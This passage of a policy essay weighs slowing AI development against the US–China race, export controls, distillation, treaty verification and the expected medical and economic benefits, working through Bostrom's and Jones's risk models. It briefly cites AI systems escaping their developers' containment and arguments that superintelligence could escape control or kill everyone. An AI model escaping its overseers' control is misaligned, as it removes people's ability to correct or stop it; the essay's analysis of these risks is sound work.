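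In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but hold each model longer before release. If they hold models for an extra six months, Chinese developers also get them six months later. China would fall further behind the best unreleased models, and the gap between released ones might not change much. But if American companies hold a model for more than about 13 months, Chinese developers could release an equivalent first through their own work. Delayed releases are a safety measure for the public rather than a way of pacing development, because companies can still use unreleased models in their own research.

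### What the result depends on

The value of drafting is the least certain part of the analysis. IFP had little evidence to calibrate its figure. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation helps at the start of reasoning training but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic reported early on as very mixed.

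Chinese developers clearly want the data. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Training on a stronger model's answers can also work very well. In an experiment that Hindustan Times describes, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. But the small model was learning from a stronger one made by the same company, which is easier than keeping up with a rival's best model.

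The result depends just as much on the compute ratio. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of total computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six. At the same 15-fold annual growth, a sixfold advantage amounts to a lead of only eight months, which would leave almost nothing for drafting to explain. RAND's figure doesn't refute IFP's, since it covers whole countries in 2025 and IFP's covers the leading developers in 2026, but it shows that the conclusion could change with a different way of counting chips.

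ChinaTalk also assumes that Chinese developers don't get much more out of each chip than American developers do. It cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

Another assumption is that China's pace stays the same. If American developers stopped using AI to speed up AI research and Chinese developers did not, Chinese progress might accelerate. If China doubled its current pace while the United States halved its own, China would close a seven-month gap in under five months. China's shortage of chips for experiments makes such an acceleration harder, but a slowdown would endanger the American lead most in this case.

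Slowing down and blocking distillation also partly conflict. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts that the problem is solved, because resellers still offer access to Claude and the steps a coding agent takes on a customer's machine remain visible. But if the blocking did work, China's lag would grow towards 13 months, and its remaining progress would no longer depend on America's. A slowdown would then start from a larger lead but wouldn't slow China down, so supporters of pacing can't claim both advantages in full.

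Some safety rules barely affect the US lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes proposals for companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help cause mass casualties. These measures cost little compared with training a model, so arguments against a long pause don't apply to them.

Qian finds that people in Washington often fear Chinese strengths that the benchmarks might miss. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers also train largely on the same internet as everyone else, and Chinese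 makes up only about 1.1% of web content. These supposed advantages would help China little during a slowdown of a year or two, though none of this proves that China couldn't catch up.

### What export controls change

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Many Chinese developers then rented computing power abroad, especially in South-East Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that route, because certain overseas data centres now need American permission to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's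 term for AI.)

Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that rented overseas computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost everything it rents, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to about 21-fold, which would add 1.3 months to the lead at the growth rate used above. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total added to 2.6 months, though chips already in China would keep working.

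The effect on particular companies could be much larger, because a flagship model needs many chips in one place. Reuters sources cited by VOA said Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles and other income, but the smaller developers need regular releases to attract investment. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months.

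Export controls therefore probably add a few months to the American lead at first. Later they might add less, since they push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Making those chips is still difficult. The Chinese company CXMT has begun producing an older generation of the fast memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of the memory it produces is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

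### Would China keep going?

Chinese developers want to lead. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes that interview and describes a Chinese press report that ByteDance's founder had banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it wouldn't take that long.

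The Chinese government, by contrast, seems more interested in putting AI to use than in reaching superintelligence first. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that they show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. However, a government trying to reach superintelligence first might not say so in a public document.

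Beijing also wants control over its country's AI models. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reported talks between the commerce ministry and Chinese developers about restricting exports of model weights. In the same period, Xi Jinping publicly reaffirmed China's support for open AI. Trivium thinks officials are trying to balance the desire for competitive models against security risks and the need to keep models controllable. If a Chinese model became good at hacking, the government could order its developer to hold it back, and Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles to this than Washington does.

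This evidence doesn't show whether China would match an American slowdown or keep racing regardless. Beijing's response to the first Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos will be better evidence. If Beijing restricts that model at home as well as abroad, the claim that China would never accept limits will be much harder to defend.

### Win, deter or negotiate?

The last step of the argument is to judge how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose a slowdown cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raised the chance that China leads from 10% to 30%. The slowdown would be worth it if a Chinese lead were less than a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. People may reject that tradeoff if they expect a Chinese lead to mean permanent authoritarian rule over the world, but would easily accept it if they expect only lost sales and influence. The numbers are invented, but any version of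 the argument needs a comparison like this, not just the claim that "we can't let China win".

Anthropic has argued for winning a clear lead first. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption have given democracies a commanding lead. In the other, China is close behind. Anthropic prefers the first scenario partly because it would avoid a neck-and-neck race, and the narrow-lead results in Armstrong's model, described earlier, support that preference. But this approach requires knowing when to stop, and when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. A country that widens its lead by speeding up also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, so it loses some of the time the lead was meant to provide.

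Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project if the rival came close to AI dominance, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to respond this way, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This requires each state to see how close its rival is, and both to agree roughly on what would justify an attack. Progress in algorithms is hard to see from outside, so a state could attack too late. It could also attack a project that was no threat, which could be disastrous between nuclear powers.

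In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between states is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. But if that is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it falls behind. A system that powerful could also escape its owner's control, or concentrate power so much that it destroys the democracy it was supposed to protect. They conclude that the two countries are closer to the assurance game described earlier than to a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. A government that expects only a strong economic and military advantage can race without contradicting itself.

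The AI Futures Project wants to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to reach an agreement. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. By the calculation above, a complete pause could last between 7 and 13 months before China caught up. That is little time for a major treaty, so the plan to resume if talks fail would have to be credible from the start. Amodei also supports talks, and wants to keep export controls on chips while they continue.

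### What the talks have produced

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, though the White House says "SI" where China's State Council says "AI". Neither government promised to limit its models or its developers.

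An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor asking how the agreement defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel.

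Trump and Xi met again that month during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Washington's new rule on overseas data centres took effect on the summit's second day.

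Trump has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The talks have made it easier for the two countries to start negotiating a slowdown, but they haven't done so.

### What a treaty could verify

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty had no inspectors but hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard that foreign observers could watch. The countries scrapped dozens of ships and largely kept to the limits for more than a decade.

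The treaty was much weaker for ships that were harder to measure or that it did not limit in total. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed by building cruisers instead, and Japan built some that were heavier than it admitted. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The largest data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. They take about two years to build, use as much power as a city and show up in satellite images. A treaty could limit how many chips each country has in them, although inspectors would also need access to the overseas sites where developers rent capacity. Competition would then shift to better algorithms, as it shifted to cruisers when treaties limited battleships. If algorithms keep becoming three to six times as efficient each year, a developer limited to today's compute could,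 in two years, train a model that would take 9 to 36 times as much compute to train now.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

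A ban on using AI to improve AI would face similar problems. The same chips can serve customers one day and run forbidden research the next, so inspectors would have to see what the software was doing, and companies and armies would resist that. A treaty that only required counting chips would be easier to verify, but a country that left it with its data centres intact could start a larger training run within days, whereas a country that left the 1922 naval treaty needed years to build new battleships.

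## Do the expected benefits justify building superhuman systems now?

Any agreement to slow down would delay whatever good superhuman AI might do. People who want to keep going say that good would be enormous. Even if they are right and AI would cure most diseases, they must also show that better use of today's models wouldn't bring most of the same benefits, and that getting those benefits a few years sooner is worth the added danger.

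### The promise of faster medicine

The best-known case for the benefits is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. They would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them. He predicts, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), that they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

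The prediction rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, so Amodei thinks the field is short of talent rather than time, and that much more talent could raise the rate of discovery tenfold.

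Amodei's examples are suggestive, but hindsight makes them look stronger than they are. People remember the good ideas that were overlooked for 25 years, and mostly forget the ones that looked just as good but failed in the laboratory. If most ideas fail, experiments limit progress more than these examples imply.

Amodei lists limits of this kind. Cells and animals take time to grow, biological data are often poor, and trials in people can take years. Suppose a treatment takes five years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but testing still takes eight years, the total falls by about a third, from 13 years to 8.5. Amodei replies that most discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once, and that AI might eventually shorten testing too. In that case the main gain would be many more new treatments, though few would reach patients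 in the first years.

The investor Marc Andreessen puts the case more bluntly. In his 2023 manifesto, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, the causes of death he lists include car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. Both objections are good. A system that prevents car crashes only needs to drive well, and counting only the lives AI saves will always favour speed.

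### Results so far

The most striking scientific results of 2026 are in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mowshowitz also lists a proof by Anthropic that VP does not equal VNP. That question is an algebraic relative of computer science's P versus NP problem, which remains unsolved.

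Mowshowitz's summary doesn't describe any independent review. A successful check in Lean shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions as written, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. If it does, AI has helped to answer a question that people had failed to answer for more than 160 years, which supports Amodei's view that extra intelligence can be very valuable.

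It is much weaker evidence about medicine. A proof doesn't require experiments on cells, animals or patients, so mathematics avoids most of the limits that Amodei lists for biology. It is also the kind of easily checked work in which models have improved fastest.

### Does medicine need superhuman AI?

A reader who commented on *Machines of Loving Grace* noticed that Amodei seems to assume AI will remain only a bit smarter than the smartest people, though much faster, for 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, Amodei says he expects AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, most of the medical benefits would arrive before AI far exceeded human ability. Patients would then lose little from limits on how capable AI may become, such as those OpenAI proposed in November.

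Still, the system he describes is well beyond current models, which fail at many short research tasks and could hardly run a whole programme of biological research. Specialised systems are another way to get such benefits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, and it can't plan a project or attack a computer network.

Some people hope for much more than cures for known diseases. Reversing ageing, for example, may require superhuman research, but nobody knows whether it is possible. The benefits that most plausibly need superhuman systems are therefore also the least certain.

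### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that superhuman AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and count only people alive today. If we waited a year, 0.73% of them would die before it arrived, while extinction would kill them all. Waiting would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it allows if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.3%.

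Shorter delays need less. By the estimate given earlier, a 60-day waiting period for each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, so it would break even if it cut the risk by 0.25 points. The result also changes a great deal with what AI can do and who counts:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people alive today count | 0.73 points |
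| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI gives everyone 10 extra years, on top of an average of 40 | 0.15 points |
| AI ends all deaths, and 10 future people count for each person alive | 0.07 points |
| The same, with 100 future people for each person alive | 0.007 points |

In the third row, people who die during the delay each miss out on 10 extra years of life, while everyone loses 50 years in an extinction, so the break-even point is a fifth of the one in the first row. In the fourth row, 11 times as many lives are lost in an extinction, but the loss from the delay is no greater than before.

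People who give future generations much weight should therefore accept long delays for small gains in safety, unless waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and superhuman AI would remove that risk, every figure in the table would rise by 0.1 points. In the last row, nearly all of the harm from delay would then come from those other dangers.

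### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this way of counting for people now alive. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

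His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

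The 97% figure does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. At that level, people would face a 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of living for another 1,400 years, an average of 42 years. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and in a later version of the model extra years count for less as lives get longer.

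The model also leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. When Bostrom adds it, the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, launching immediately is best.

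Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5% because he assumes that people have 40 years left on average and face the same chance of death every year. But real death rates rise steeply with age, and only 0.73% of people die this year. The last column below shows the result of his calculation with 0.73% instead.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.73% death rate |
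|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The lower rate is more accurate for short waits but too low for long ones, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The best wait in the second and third rows is therefore probably between the values in the two columns. Even so, Bostrom's finding that the best wait is usually short depends heavily on a death rate more than three times the real one.

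Caring less about the distant future justifies a longer wait, while expecting a much better life after AI justifies a shorter one. Progress in ordinary medicine would also weaken the case for hurry. Bostrom gives the example of treatments, developed without advanced AI, that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years does now.

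In his more detailed models, the best choice is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a pause that covered only deployment would leave some of the danger, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A developer also needs a lead over its rivals to pause alone, and current leads are short.

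He also warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. It could push development into secret or military projects, or let hardware and algorithms keep improving until progress resumes with a dangerous leap. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to try again when it mattered. These risks are plausible, but his models don't include them, so the models can't show how often a pause would do more harm than good.

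Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, he adds that he left out the effect on future generations to save space. A reader discussing the paper predicted that people would ignore such caveats and quote the surgery metaphor as general support for acceleration. That is a fair worry, since the effect on future generations changes the answer more than anything in the paper's tables.

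### How much danger is extra wealth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger that would justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by a rate *g* of 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. But each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as:

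v < g / δ

Here *v* is the value people place on a year of life divided by what they consume in a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is less than *v*, so society shouldn't start. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should continue until people are rich enough that *v* reaches 10.

The time this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

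| γ | Consumption rises to | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ at 2, Jones's figures imply that well-being equals 7 − 1/c, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is then 6 today, 6.5 after one doubling, 6.75 after two, and 7 with infinite wealth. Even for infinite wealth, a society should risk at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Ordinary growth would make people richer anyway, which halves that limit to about 7%.

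In Jones's second model, society faces a risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or more, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy decade can be worth as much as the one before. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, unless γ is close to 1. Jones considers such a low value unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth.

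In this model, with infinite wealth and γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The rise reflects the longer lives of all future generations, but it doesn't show that society should hurry, because the model only compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. If society could have the same medicine ten years later at half the risk, those generations would lose very little by waiting.

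Jones accepts that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the danger. Tom Houlden extended the model to allow for this, and his 2025 correction to *‘The AI Dilemma’* finds that a pause is best in some cases.

Society can also pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much it should spend, and his earlier figures give a rough idea. If Americans value a life at about $10 million, cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion nationwide. That is more than 40 times what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

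### Who takes the risk, and who gains?

Bostrom's model estimates what would serve people's interests on average, which leaves open who has the right to decide. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody has asked most of the world's people whether they want superhuman AI, and few of them can vote in the countries building it.

Supporters of speed can reply that a delay would also lead to the deaths of people who never consented to it, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks waiting does no harm. But it doesn't justify leaving the choice to a few companies, because legislatures could make that choice openly and change course later. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and lists time for public debate as an advantage of slowing down.

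People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Jones's first model gives a similar result for income. With γ at 2, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for somebody with half the average consumption and 0.8% for somebody with twice the average.

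This makes caution seem to suit rich people better than poor people, but only if poor people receive the benefits. If growth goes mainly to the owners of AI companies and poor people can't afford new treatments, they face the same risk of extinction but gain much less. Bostrom sets aside how countries and individuals would share the gains, and Jones assumes the same rate of growth for everyone.

Developers' own incentives may lead them to accept too much risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. But he found that actors who cared only about their own survival would accept even more risk. Better safety methods might then not reduce the risk much, because such an actor could respond by launching earlier.

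### How large is the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers cannot precisely choose or inspect the goals of the systems they train, and a system much more capable than people could pursue the wrong goals too effectively for anyone to stop it, so humanity would not get a second attempt. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms.

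Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies, and the human species ends. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. But the deaths he describes are those of people alive today, who would die over the coming decades, as every generation has, while their children carry on. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future will find his reply incomplete.

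Bostrom's model doesn't support haste if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk. If the risk is 99% today and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best choice under the model is to wait 16 years, even with the high death rate Bostrom assumes. The risk at launch would then be 19%, which Yudkowsky and Soares would find appalling. They also doubt that current safety research can reduce the risk at anything like that rate. If the research makes no progress and the risk stays at 99%, the best choice under the model is never to launch.

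Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices, and that good choices can make it very small. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He is surely right that their choices matter, since a careful developer runs less risk than a reckless one. It's harder to know whether care can make the danger very small. The escapes at OpenAI in September show that developers can't yet reliably contain the systems they already have.

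In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's and Amodei's work abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58, so he would gain more than most people from an early success, but he is unsure whether AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His December essay argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever rivals do. Applying this principle still requires an estimate of the danger. Hardly anyone would dispute the principle if destruction were likely, but if the risk were one in a thousand, the deaths during a long delay would be a strong reason not to delay, at least for people who consider only those alive today.

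### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers. The statement didn't specify how much support or agreement would be enough, so a ban on these terms could last far longer than some of its supporters intended.

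The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute has a clear position of its own, and few people would reject proof of safety when a survey mentions no drawback to requiring it. Fewer respondents might have supported waiting if the question had also mentioned slower medical progress.

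The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Respondents were far more open to AI that helps develop medicines than to AI in personal matters such as relationships. Many people apparently want the medical benefits but don't want AI everywhere. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and the mathematical results of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

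### Does the money depend on the argument?

Developers can keep raising money even if the benefits don't justify the danger. Investors need paying customers, who may want help with programming rather than cures for diseases. Investors also have little financial reason to account for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue them or value their shares. We can infer from the scale of investment that people expect profits from AI, but almost nothing about whether superhuman systems are worth the risk to everyone else.

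Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful market forces drive the development of AI and make many of its benefits seem inevitable. This weakens the humanitarian case, including the promise of earlier cures, for any one company to move quickly. If a company's withdrawal delayed the best models by seven weeks, the length of a typical lead, a cut in risk of only 0.1 percentage points would offset the delay. The company could still argue on safety grounds that less careful rivals would take its place.

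The argument from benefits probably matters more for recruitment and politics than for investment. Researchers may be more willing to work on a dangerous project if they expect it to save lives, and legislators may hesitate to slow it. But investors can lose confidence for reasons unrelated to the value of curing disease, as they did in November.
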